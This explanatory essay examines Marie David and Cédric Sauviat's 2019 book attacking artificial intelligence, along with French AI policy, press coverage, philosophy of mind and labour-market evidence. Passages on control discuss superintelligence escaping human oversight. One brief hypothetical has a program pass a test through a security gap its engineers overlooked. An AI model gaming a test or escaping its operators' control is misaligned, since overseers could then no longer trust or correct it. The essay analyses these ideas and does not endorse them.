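# Marie David's warning against AI in "Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie"

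## Marie David, the 2019 book and its public record

Marie David is a French engineer who wrote *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism") with Cédric Sauviat. Éditions du Rocher published the book, a general critique of artificial intelligence (AI), in 2019. David and Sauviat argue that AI conveys a false picture of human beings, that it endangers work, institutions and democracy, and that societies need not accept it as the next stage of progress.

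### The authors and their association

David and Sauviat both graduated from the École Polytechnique, the state engineering school that has long supplied France with senior officials and heads of industry. David went on to lead several teams in banking and insurance that worked on AI and "big data", the analysis of very large collections of records. Sauviat ran a company. These facts come from the author notes to Sauviat and David's *La nouvelle barbarie* (the ebook's short title). David had therefore managed work of the kind the book attacks, which gives her considerable authority on how companies use such tools, but less on what a mind is.

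According to the same notes, Sauviat had campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI and spoke regularly in the media. The notes name no organisation, but de Ganay and Gillot (2017) do, in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*. Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, were writing for the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. On 24 November 2016 they heard Sauviat as president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA, the French association against artificial intelligence). Marie David came with him, and they list her as an engineer, an "éditrice" (a publisher or editor) and a member of the association's board. She is almost certainly the Marie David who wrote the 2019 book with Sauviat, since she was an engineer and appeared beside him three years before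 it came out, although the name is common in France and the book's author notes mention no work in publishing.

The hearing showed that the AFCIA wanted an outright ban on AI research. It planned a national campaign to give citizens arguments against the prevailing talk of happy "disruption", and it hoped to make young people doubt a technology whose short-term appeal they saw more easily than its long-term effects. It meant to translate its case into English, Chinese and German because it thought a purely national effort would only weaken the French economy. It expected opposition to AI to turn violent eventually, and wanted a reasoned, non-violent movement in place before then. By its own account, it was the only one of many groups critical of digital technology to treat AI as the heart of the problem.

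That seems slightly at odds with the author notes, which say only that Sauviat wants a debate to emerge. The two may be consistent, since people who want a ban have every reason to want a debate first. But the publisher's presentation of Sauviat and David's book does not mention the association, a ban, or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), the subject with which the 2016 testimony began. De Ganay and Gillot also wrote up that testimony in reported speech as the association's position, without separating David's words from Sauviat's. The hearing therefore shows which cause David had joined by 2016, but not which of the association's positions she held herself or which of them carried over into the book.

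### The book and the AI it describes

The publisher presents the book's thesis as a reply to the GAFA (the French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), which claim that AI's growing role in daily life is for our own good. In this account, Sauviat and David argue that AI differs from other technologies because it contains a philosophy. It promotes the idea that humans and machines are equivalent, and so makes it possible to imagine thought without a thinker. AI also imitates people, and sometimes outdoes them, in justice, medicine and the organisation of work. The two engineers fear that people will become passive, that relations between them will break down and that democracy will lose its foundations. In exchange, society gets new services, some of them useful, whose profits go mainly to the GAFA. Sauviat and David therefore reject the idea that AI is the irrevocable direction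 of history.

The publisher's presentation is a sales text a few paragraphs long. It is good evidence of which theses David and Sauviat put forward, and of which ones their publisher thought would sell the book, but it contains almost none of their reasoning. It also presents the theses as joint, so none of them can be attributed to David alone.

The common meaning of "AI" has shifted since those paragraphs appeared. In 2026 most people who hear the term think first of a chatbot, but ChatGPT, which made chatbots widely known, came out only in November 2022. The presentation opens with geolocation, automatic replies to emails, and offers matched to a shopper's tastes. This software works in the background, and many of its users would not have called it AI. The examples presumably come first to show readers who associate AI with robots that they already live with it.

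Much of this software relies on machine learning. An engineer supplies past examples instead of writing the rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A shop's website can show running shoes to one visitor and a pram to the next without a theory of either person, by using the records of earlier customers who clicked on similar things. De Ganay and Gillot report that in 2016 the AFCIA described AI as a very empirical science with three ingredients: algorithms, data and calibration. Anyone could copy many of the algorithms, but the skill of calibrating a system so that it worked was scarce, and companies such as Google DeepMind kept it to themselves.

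Banks and insurers were early and heavy users of AI. *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis's study of how the French press and social media discussed AI, quotes a Twitter post of the period that advertises nine uses of data science in banking, from risk modelling to personalised marketing. David worked in this sector. On Facebook between 2016 and 2019, a third of the discussion concerned image recognition, self-driving vehicles, voice assistants, medical applications and conferences about AI. A French reader of the book in 2019 would have had in mind both tools already in everyday use and others still being tested.

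### France in 2018 and 2019

The book came out a year after President Emmanuel Macron presented a national AI strategy for France in 2018. The United States had announced one in 2016 and China in 2017. Cédric Villani, a politician and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, led the mission whose report helped to define the French strategy (Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2026). The strategy and the report appeared within days of each other. Tsimpoukis links both to the government's wish to turn France into a "start-up nation" that would solve economic and social problems through innovation. A second motive was digital sovereignty, the hope of depending less on American technology companies.

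The parliamentary office that heard David and Sauviat in 2016 was soon led by Villani, who wrote the best-known official case for developing AI. According to a later record of the Assemblée nationale, he was president of the office when the government gave him his mission, and the office's 2017 report was its first on AI. Nothing suggests that David and Sauviat's testimony influenced him, and the strategy went in the opposite direction from the one they had urged.

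The parliamentary inquiry also gives some indication of how much room critics had. De Ganay and Gillot held nineteen bilateral hearings on six days between 25 October and 30 November 2016, mostly with researchers, officials and entrepreneurs. Their write-up of the AFCIA's hearing fills about ten pages, while most of the others fill two or three. On 19 January 2017 the office held a public hearing with five round tables. The speakers included the head of public affairs at Google France, Facebook's director of public affairs for Europe and the director of a research centre that Microsoft shares with the French institute Inria. No one from the AFCIA was on the list of speakers, although the inquiry had heard the association at length.

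The French writer Sadin (2018) had also attacked AI at book length, a year before David and Sauviat published *La nouvelle barbarie*. *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, an essay of some 300 pages, deplores modern society's obsession with AI. Sadin already presented AI as hostile to human beings in the subtitle, which translates as "anatomy of a radical antihumanism".

### Who had the floor in the press

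Tsimpoukis offers the best available measure of how much space newspapers gave to such views. The study collected 13,795 articles containing the words "intelligence artificielle" or "deep learning" (a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple computing units), published by nine national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022. It also collected about 3.6 million posts from X, then called Twitter, and 63,213 from Facebook.

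Tsimpoukis analysed the articles in two main parts. The first used a method that cuts texts into short segments and groups them by the words that tend to occur together. Segments with "start-up", "funding" and "minister" would fall into one group, for instance, and segments with "camera", "police" and "freedoms" into another. Tsimpoukis treats each group as a frame, a way of talking about AI that emphasises some aspects and leaves others out. The second part extracted the names of people and organisations and mapped which ones appeared together.

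Press coverage of AI rose sharply in 2018, to its highest level since the current wave of interest began around 2015, and its subjects changed. From 2016 to 2019, frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press corpus, and frames about the international economy of AI and the big American and Chinese technology companies made up another 18%. The change was more abrupt on X. Before 2018, users had discussed jobs, science fiction, the relationship between humans and machines, and people's unease about AI. After Macron's announcement, they turned to conferences, forums and business applications, with some discussion of ethics. David and Sauviat's book, in which the relationship between humans and machines is a central subject, came out just after X users had begun to discuss that subject less.

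The map of names for 2016 to 2019 has four main clusters:

- technology companies and their heads, among them Google, Apple, Amazon, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg;
- French and European politics, with Macron, the economy minister Bruno Le Maire, Villani and the European Commission;
- car manufacturers;
- defence, aerospace and security companies such as Airbus and Thales.

Tsimpoukis concludes that industry and government monopolised the discourse. The one exception is a small cluster around the left-wing daily *L'Humanité*, the trade union CGT, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

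"Monopolised" is a strong word for what the method can show, because a count of names does not distinguish praise from attack. An article that accuses Google of spying adds to Google's total just as one about its latest product does. Two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, also supplied half of all the articles, while the Catholic daily *La Croix* supplied 535 and *L'Humanité* 268, so the corpus will name many companies and ministers whatever other newspapers published. Tsimpoukis accepts that the selection may miss more critical perspectives. Still, the finding that companies and government accounted for most of the names and set much of the agenda looks safe, since it agrees with studies of the British and Dutch press.

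Newspapers did report criticism of AI, but mostly objections to particular uses. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported on surveillance systems in French cities, and in 2019 *Libération* covered a trial of facial recognition at the Nice carnival, where local opponents worried about what the police might later connect to the cameras. From 2020 the press divided along political lines. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* wrote more about facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about the economy and innovation. The press thus became more open to criticism of AI after David and Sauviat had published, but to a different kind from theirs. Journalists covering a camera at a carnival have a place, a date and an opponent to quote, but they have none of these when covering the claim that AI rests on a mistaken idea of the person.

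None of this measures how the press received *La nouvelle barbarie*. The map of names includes only those that occur together more than thirty times, so two authors with a dozen reviews and interviews between them would not appear on it. The corpus also excludes radio, television and magazines. Reviews, interviews and broadcasts from 2019 are hard to trace elsewhere too, as are later op-eds that are certainly by this Marie David rather than a namesake. The difficulty of tracing them is no reason to think that critics or readers ignored the book.

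## The philosophical argument: people, machines and control

The publisher's presentation gives the philosophical argument of Sauviat and David in three sentences, then turns to its social consequences. Readers have to supply some of the reasoning themselves. With as few additions as possible, it runs:

| Step | In the presentation? |
|---|---|
| AI is not a technology like others, because it contains a view of life and of the human being. | Stated |
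| That view makes person and machine equivalent. | Stated |
| Machines think, although nobody inside them experiences anything. | Supplied |
| It therefore becomes possible to imagine thought without a subject, an idea that denies subjectivity. | Stated |
| A society that adopts this idea comes to disregard subjectivity. | Supplied |
| People become passive. | Stated, as a risk |

A subject, in this sense, is someone who has experiences. A widow who reads a letter of condolence is moved by it, but a program can file the same letter in the right folder and draft a polite answer without experiencing anything. "Thought without a subject" (*pensée sans sujet*) is thinking conceived like the program's, as a process that needs no one to experience it.

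The argument depends on the supplied premise that machines are not subjects. Without it, if people are subjects and machines are equivalent to people, then machines would be subjects too, and the world would contain more subjectivity than before. David and Sauviat therefore need opponents who believe both that machines think and that they are not subjects. Such opponents are easy to find, since many people say their phone understands them and have no qualms about switching it off.

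The step to passivity is weaker. In the presentation, the word *ainsi* ("thus") ties passivity to AI's success in imitating and sometimes surpassing people, not to the denial of subjectivity. The AFCIA's 2016 testimony to de Ganay and Gillot describes a similar mechanism. In it, people who consider a machine more expert than themselves give up their own judgement because they assume it is always right, even though nobody understands why it decides as it does. This could happen to someone with no opinion about minds, such as a driver who trusts a satnav's map too much and follows it into a field. Much of the book's social warning could therefore hold even if its philosophical argument fails.

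It is also doubtful that AI is so different from other technologies. *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation between the philosopher Anne Alombert, Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, opens with Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either. If Kranzberg is right, clocks and printing presses also changed how people saw themselves, and AI is one more case. David and Sauviat's best answer is that AI is modelled on the human mind. Cars didn't change how people thought about their legs, but people compare themselves with a technology that has "intelligence" in its name from the start.

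### What "barbarism" means

The presentation uses the word "barbarism" only in its title and does not define it. De Ganay and Gillot's write-up of the AFCIA hearing does not use the word, but it records what the association meant by civilisation. The AFCIA argued that civilisation rests on people's ability to understand one another, which they have because they share a single human condition, and that this natural understanding would disappear in a world of ordinary humans, enhanced humans and robots. On this reading, barbarism would be the state of a society whose members no longer recognise one another as the same kind of being. This is an inference from a text three years older than the book, though it fits the fear expressed in the presentation that AI will destroy human relations.

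The AFCIA cited the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that totalitarian regimes aim to make people superfluous, and said this was exactly the programme of AI, "in a quite different field of ideas". It was referring to researchers who describe AI as the next stage of natural evolution. Nazism and Stalinism had each explained the past by a single law, of race or of class, and concluded that people should speed up its effects. According to the AFCIA, those researchers do the same with intelligence. The comparison may be fair to the few who argue this way, but it is unfair to most of the people who build or buy AI, who have practical tasks such as sorting invoices in mind and no theory of evolution.

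Labourdette (2026), in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, summarises the book as a critique that traces AI back to a civilisational project that David and Sauviat consider antihumanist. This summary is closer to the Arendt passage than to the presentation, because a project needs people to pursue it, whereas a technology might "contain" a philosophy that nobody intended.

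The title also recalls *La barbarie* (1987), by the French philosopher Michel Henry. According to the publisher of the English edition, *Barbarism* (2012), Henry saw barbarism as the result of a devaluation of human life and culture, and traced it to the spread of quantification, scientific method and technology into every part of modern life. Like Henry, David and Sauviat protest against knowledge that leaves out what it is like to be alive. But they single out AI, while Henry's target is much wider and would include a school that ranks its pupils by test scores alone, even if it used no computers. There is no evidence that Henry influenced them. The AFCIA did, however, adopt Jacques Ellul's account of a technical system that pursues performance for its own sake. The association added that such a system would end up excluding the people it should serve.

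### Objections and replies

A person can use a machine without accepting any theory of mind. A bank clerk who runs a loan application through a scoring program may regard it as a complicated table. The best reply is that an institution can treat people and machines as equivalent even if none of its members believes they are. The AFCIA claimed in 2016 that a robot cost a company about as much as a worker for a given task. A manager who compares the two costs is already treating worker and robot as interchangeable, whatever that manager thinks about consciousness. But the comparison covers only their output for one purpose. Mill owners compared weavers with looms in the same way, and few people concluded that the two were the same kind of thing. David and Sauviat would need evidence that living with AI changes what people believe about persons, and the presentation offers none.

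Functionalists would reject the premise of this complaint. They define a mental state by what it does, not what it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, wincing and avoidance. A brain can be in that state, and in principle so could something else. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil takes a similar view, arguing, as Labourdette notes, that computation can reproduce the mind. This kind of equivalence does not demean people, because grief hurts no less when someone has described its causes and effects. If a machine had the same organisation, we would have a reason to treat the machine better, not to treat people worse.

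David and Sauviat could answer that people rarely draw the generous conclusion. Users routinely copy, pause and delete programs, and someone who learns to think of a colleague as a kind of program may start to treat the colleague the same way. This fear is reasonable, but it concerns how people apply functionalism and doesn't show that the theory is false.

The AFCIA had stood close to the functionalists. In its 2016 testimony, the association described intelligence as the manifestation of a processor's computing power, whether the processor is a brain or a microchip, and inferred that nothing prevents an artificial consciousness from emerging. This is nearly the equivalence the book attacks, and a conscious machine would be a thinking subject, whereas the book describes AI as thought without a subject. Perhaps David and Sauviat had changed their minds by 2019, or perhaps the association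 had borrowed the researchers' premise to show where it led. The testimony is also inconsistent. In it, the association went on to say that nobody knows where the boundary between the living and the artificial lies, and that AI systems exchange information so freely that they count as one system without separate individuals. This last claim is much closer to the book's view.

The same testimony contrasts "mechanists", for whom the brain is a processor, with "spiritualists", for whom something in it goes beyond calculation. It argues that the danger is concrete even if the spiritualists are right, because a system would still make choices like a human being's while differing from humans in its nature and working in ways they could not follow. This is the strongest version of the case because it does not depend on which view of the mind is correct.

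If machines do not think, one may also ask how they can "surpass" anybody. The answer has to be that they surpass people in performance and not in understanding. Besnier, Besse and Duquesne, in *Intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed written after the success of ChatGPT, say as much: algorithms simulate and surpass some cognitive functions, but have nothing in common with human intelligence. (Jean-Michel Besnier is the philosopher whose vision of humans and robots living in harmony the AFCIA had dismissed in 2016 as outdated.)

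The classic argument for the distinction is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese, and uses a rulebook to work out which symbols to send back. A Chinese speaker outside would think the answers came from someone who understands Chinese, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program, which also handles symbols by rule, does not understand them either. Critics reply that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Labourdette thinks the argument still holds for understanding in the strong sense, but does not quite describe today's language models or settle what happens in a conversation with one.

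David and Sauviat can accept all of this. A system that performs better but understands nothing is still a formidable competitor, and arguably a worse thing to defer to. But accepting it weakens the claim that the equivalence between people and machines is inherent in AI. If machines merely perform, the equivalence is a mistake that some people make about AI.

### Alombert's different question

Alombert makes the same point in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, a February 2025 essay. She objects to terms such as "machine learning" and "conversational agent" because they credit devices with abilities that belong to people. She draws on two earlier French philosophers. Gilbert Simondon criticised the "mythical representation of the robot" as a double of man with a soul of its own. In 1980, Georges Canguilhem complained that a useful scientific model had become propaganda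 that hid decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

David and Sauviat find the false picture of the human being in the technology, while Alombert finds it in the sales talk. In her view, critics who repeat that talk with alarm help the sellers. She places the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others warned of "digital minds", in the same mythology as Kurzweil's promises. By that standard, the AFCIA's testimony on superintelligence also belongs to that mythology.

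Alombert thinks we should ask what happens to people when industry automates writing, rather than whether machines will think. She draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the Egyptian king Thamus warns the inventor of writing that citizens who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and repeat what they have not understood. Writing is a *pharmakon*, both a remedy and a poison. She argues that someone who asks ChatGPT for a letter gives up more than memory, because composing a letter also means imagining its reader. She adds that language models systematically eliminate novelty, since they compute the most probable sequence of signs. That claim goes too far, because a program can combine likely pieces into a text or a proof that nobody has written before, but the person who asks for the letter still loses the practice of composing it.

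She also argues that the harm comes from near-monopolies that develop digital tools to automate expression and collect data, and is not intrinsic to the technology. She cites Wikipedia, where contributors debate and correct one another's work under public rules, as proof that algorithms can serve collective intelligence. If she is right, AI has no philosophy of its own, and different owners and designs could give it a better one. David and Sauviat might answer that Wikipedia is a poor comparison because people write its articles, whereas a language model exists to produce sentences that no person has composed, whoever owns it.

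### Transhumanism and superintelligence

Superintelligence and transhumanism (the movement to surpass human biological limits through technology) are both missing from the presentation. David and Sauviat's statements on record about them date from 2016 and were made in the AFCIA's name. The association put the AI of the day at the level of a mouse, and expected it to reach human level in 2025 and a thousand times human level by 2030. These dates look much less eccentric now than they did then, but the reasoning behind them was poor, because it extrapolated from computing power and left out the data and calibration that the association itself counted as ingredients of AI.

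It also held that all current AI research was heading towards superintelligence, deliberately or not. Claude Berrou, an information theorist who spoke to the same inquiry four days later, estimated that more than 95% of the scientific community was mainly interested in the intelligence of the senses, such as recognising faces. But he too thought that machines with many more artificial neurons than the human cortex would probably exist one day.

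Some transhumanists propose merging with machines to escape domination by them. The AFCIA called this suicide because changing someone's intelligence changes their personality, so the person who hoped to survive the merger would cease to exist. It also called the plan naive, because the superintelligent half of such a hybrid would soon act on its own. As it stands, the first argument would also apply to a good education, which changes a person's intelligence too. A defender could reply that pupils change by coming to understand things for themselves, whereas an implant could change someone without that understanding. In practice, the association was more moderate than its rhetoric. It left interventions on the body to bioethics committees and opposed in principle only those that use AI to alter cognition.

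The AFCIA's broader social objection to transhumanism was that if some people were enhanced and others not, racism would acquire an objective basis and ethics could lose its common reference points. Yet the AFCIA had taken some of its best arguments from the transhumanist movement. It relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the risks of superintelligence, and *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. The essay places him among those who want to slow or even halt advanced AI, and contrasts them with technological optimists who oppose safety-centred approaches. Rejecting transhumanism as a whole therefore means rejecting some of the AFCIA's closest allies on the control of AI.

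### Dependence and escape

"Losing control" of AI can mean that people come to depend on machines that do exactly what their operators want, or that a machine does what its operators tried to prevent. The AFCIA distinguished between the two. It argued that even if engineers solved the technical problem of control, malicious use would remain, as would a "practical alienation", by which it meant that humans would consent to their own subordination.

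The passivity in the presentation is dependence of this kind. In the AFCIA's account, a person whose digital assistant and robots provide everything no longer needs other people, and so loses the sense of reciprocity. Sadin fears something similar but stresses authority over comfort, arguing that AI is presented as more reliable than people at stating the truth, and that its pronouncements turn into instructions. Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, treats the problem as psychological and social harm and proposes a "psycho-socio-pathology" of digital life. Labourdette does not think the harm is built in. Someone who lets a program record a conversation may pay closer attention to the other person, and whether attention improves or declines depends on the user's intention. That seems right about careful users but is less reassuring about everyone else, since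 the AFCIA worried that people would stop noticing what they had handed over.

The AFCIA went further than the experts it cited on the risk of AI escaping human control. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted researchers to solve the control problem before building a human-level system. They feared a repeat of what happened with nuclear weapons. According to the AFCIA, scientists were still discovering major effects of the bomb, such as nuclear winter, decades after its first use. The AFCIA argued that the control problem is impossible to solve by definition, because no one can give a system ever more autonomy and also keep it under control.

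This argument is too quick, because a hospital gives its surgeons great autonomy and can still suspend them. Such control requires a supervisor who can tell when something has gone wrong, and the AFCIA argued that a human brain cannot imagine what happens in one a thousand times more intelligent. That makes control very hard, perhaps too hard to rely on, but not contradictory. The AFCIA's argument also weakens its own prediction that a superintelligence would seize its independence from a human partner, since nobody can know that without knowing what the superintelligence would value. Not knowing its values is still a good reason for caution.

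An actual escape would bear on only part of David and Sauviat's case. Suppose a company told a program to pass a test, and the program got the answers through a security gap that the company's engineers had overlooked. The program would not have needed experiences to do this, and no one at the company would have had to believe that people and machines are equivalent. The incident would support the 2016 warning about autonomy, but not the claim that AI carries a false picture of the human being. It would be evidence that people were becoming passive only if the engineers had stopped checking because they trusted the machine.

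## Work, institutions and the case for restricting AI

Sauviat and David's claims about society could be true even if they are wrong about minds, but those claims would then need separate evidence. The evidence is strongest for their claims about work. An employer who adopts AI can dismiss people, stop replacing those who leave, or keep the same staff and take the judgement out of their jobs. Layoff figures include only the dismissals, and no count of jobs measures the loss of judgement.

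### Lost jobs and missing hires

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise its main finding in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

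According to the researchers, employers cut these jobs by hiring fewer people, not by laying workers off. If an office of a hundred people loses ten in a year to retirement and better offers and hires six, it shrinks to ninety-six without dismissing anyone, and the four people who would have got the other jobs will never know they missed out.

It is less clear that AI is responsible. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending a fifteen-year trend, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also found that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the whole economy it hardly changed. This points more directly to AI, although the average includes the boom years, when technology companies were especially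 eager to hire.

RAISE US also has partners with a stake in the answer. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This could bias the report either way, because AI companies would rather not be blamed for missing jobs but benefit when employers believe that AI can do office work.

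A better test compares workplaces that AI affects more with those it affects less. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, does this for people aged 22 to 24, using administrative records that match workers to employers. It ranks combinations of industry and state (software firms in California, say) by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of these young people fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from a drop in hiring. The hiring rate, which is the number of hires divided by the number of young employees, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. A firm with 75 young employees that hires 15 a year has the same rate as one with 100 that hires 20.

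The drop in hiring began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but few companies could have rebuilt their work around a chatbot within months. Either employers held back on hiring in anticipation, or something else was already under way. The paper gives some support to the second explanation, finding signs that employment and hiring trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic and suggesting remote work as one possible reason. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, though apparently not the sudden drop in hires. AI is probably one cause of the missing jobs for young people in exposed industries, which is a serious harm but a much narrower one than the end of work.

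### Control over one's own task

The publisher's presentation of Sauviat and David's book mentions the organisation of work but not unemployment. Their closest ally on this point may be the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who published *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism") in 2025. Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, means breaking a job into small standard tasks that managers can plan and time. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of Carbonell's book, the historian François Jarrige explains that Carbonell thinks AI extends this method to skilled professions, including journalism, translation and cancer treatment.

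Translation is the clearest case. Translators used to read a text, decide how it should sound and rewrite it in another language. Now they often correct a machine's draft. The job still exists, so the employment figures do not change, but the interesting part is gone and the rest is tiring. Carbonell calls this "machinic dispossession" and says it makes the worker an appendage of the machine.

Case studies like these can show how the loss happens but not how common it is. A study of that could follow two groups of translators, one with the software and one without, and record their hourly earnings and how often they are allowed to reject the draft altogether. Some translators surely gain control, for example by leaving instruction manuals to the machine and keeping the novels for themselves. Whether they gain or lose it depends on who chooses what to hand over, and according to Carbonell,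 companies usually do.

Carbonell, however, sees AI as a more radical form of a project of control that began in the late nineteenth century, whereas David and Sauviat insist that AI is not a technology like others. If he is right, restricting AI would leave the older methods of control in place, and workers would gain more from a say in how their employers organise production. He also stresses that AI depends on much human labour. Jarrige connects this with the sociologist Antonio Casilli's research on the badly paid people, mostly in poorer countries, who label images and moderate content. The publisher's presentation does not mention these workers.

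### Justice and medicine

According to the presentation, AI challenges people in justice and medicine and sometimes surpasses them. A patient with a tumour has every reason to want the better diagnosis, so this isn't obviously an objection to AI. The harm must lie in how AI affects the professionals, most plausibly by leading them to defer to it when they should not.

Researchers could measure how far doctors defer to a program by giving them the same scans without advice, with correct advice from the program, and with advice the researchers know to be wrong, then counting how many abandon a correct diagnosis after bad advice. But deference can still benefit patients. Suppose a doctor alone errs in ten cases out of a hundred and the program errs in five. A doctor who always follows the program errs in five, so patients are better off on average, even if the doctor alone would have diagnosed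 some of those five correctly. To establish net harm, David and Sauviat would need to show that deference does more harm than the program's accuracy does good, or that doctors lose their skill over the years and can no longer tell when the program has failed.

Claims about AI's benefits need the same kind of evidence. In a debate at the Assemblée nationale, the digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI already saves lives by detecting cancers very early and by speeding up the search for treatments and vaccines, as with covid-19, but he gave no figures. Early detection doesn't always save a life, because some tumours would never have caused harm and others kill despite treatment. A faster search for a vaccine takes no decisions away from doctors treating patients, so David and Sauviat could welcome it without conceding any of their argument.

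Accuracy is harder to establish in courts than in medicine. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison on the basis of a risk score, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have offended if free. A defendant is also entitled to reasons. A doctor may reasonably use a test that works in ways nobody fully understands, but a judge who cannot explain a sentence has failed at part of the job, even if the sentence is right. The objection to deferring to a program is therefore stronger in justice than in medicine, and it would remain even if the program made fewer mistakes than judges.

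### Human relations and democracy

The presentation warns that AI could leave human relations "destroyed". To test this, researchers would have to assign some volunteers a digital companion at random, give the others none, and count how often each group saw friends and family over the following months. A survey showing that heavy chatbot users have fewer friends would not be enough, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Even if the experiment found a clear drop in contact, that would be far less than the destruction of human relations.

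A more modest position does not depend on that evidence. In its *Manifeste pour une IA éthique et démocratique* of November 2025, the Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic forum on social questions, asked people not to delegate human relations, moral judgement or creativity to AI. Someone can follow this advice because they think a condolence letter should come from a friend, whatever research finds about loneliness.

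The claim that AI threatens democracy covers several fears, including manipulation and unrest. In *Le capitalisme cognitif et l’agression de la démocratie*, published in the spring of the year David and Sauviat's book came out, Alexandre (2019) called AI a cluster bomb for liberal democracy because it helps digital giants, their customers and intelligence services understand and influence people. Jarrige cites Laurent Alexandre among the digital prophets who praise AI and warn against timidity, so people could fear manipulation in 2019 without opposing AI. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told Boak that AI could cause enough unemployment to destabilise American democracy. Testing these fears would require evidence on whether AI-made messages change votes and whether places that lose more office jobs turn against democratic institutions. Alexandre and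 Raimondo make predictions without offering such evidence.

A third fear is that governments promote AI without asking the public. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay poll in which only 8% of French people wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe. CeSIA works on AI safety and has its own position on the issue, and people who do not want to accelerate AI may be content with its current pace. Still, the result suggests that officials are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is. That is a fault in how France makes policy, which voters can correct without deciding whether AI is hostile to democracy.

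### Who gets the money

David and Sauviat claim that the new services mainly enrich the GAFA. Checking this would require comparing the profits of the companies that sell AI, the savings of the companies that use it, and the value to users of services that are often free. In its 2022 introduction to a set of interviews, La Vie des Idées, a French online review, observed that the data economy leads to a concentrated market in which very few large companies take the gains. This agrees with the book, but it describes platforms before ChatGPT and leaves out the benefit to users.

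The best figures suggest a different winner. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the occupations where AI does the most work. They compared wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. If pay in two groups of occupations moves in parallel for years and one group falls behind once AI arrives, the gap is an estimate of AI's effect. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, and they detected none among top earners. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

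Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, infer that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. If so, AI benefits any bank, insurer or retailer that uses it, as well as the companies that sell it. The inference is uncertain, since employers may have used some of the savings to lower prices, and one company's chatbot is an imperfect guide to AI as a whole. They also found no detectable effect on employment. This can be consistent with the Census Bureau paper, because workers aged 22 to 24 are a small part of most occupations and a 12% fall among them would barely change the total.

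The acronym "GAFA" is also dated, since it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the best-known chatbots. David and Sauviat were right to ask who profits, but the answer now includes companies outside that group.

### From harm to restriction

The book seems to argue that a society should at least limit AI because, although AI's services are effective and sometimes useful, the profits go mostly to a few companies and the harms fall on society as a whole. On this reading, a society can refuse AI because it is not an irrevocable "sens de l'Histoire", a phrase that means both the direction and the meaning of history.

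The case for restricting AI also requires the premise that some feasible restriction would prevent more harm than it caused. Rejecting the idea that AI is inevitable shows only that people have a choice. This still matters, because believing that AI is inevitable can make it so. A school may buy AI tools because it expects employers to demand them, and employers may demand them because they expect their rivals to, without anyone deciding whether AI should be adopted. Tsimpoukis found that between 2016 and 2019, AI training courses and jobs that required AI skills made up 11.36% of the French discussion of AI on Facebook, slightly more than ethics and the threat to jobs combined (10.74%). Jarrige describes a similar fatalism in companies, schools and public offices today.

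David and Sauviat rejected inevitability in their book, but there is no record of what they wanted people to choose. The book's presentation contains no call for a law, limit, moratorium or ban, and its note on Sauviat mentions only his campaign for a debate. Their association wanted a ban on AI research in 2016, but that does not establish what the two of them proposed in 2019.

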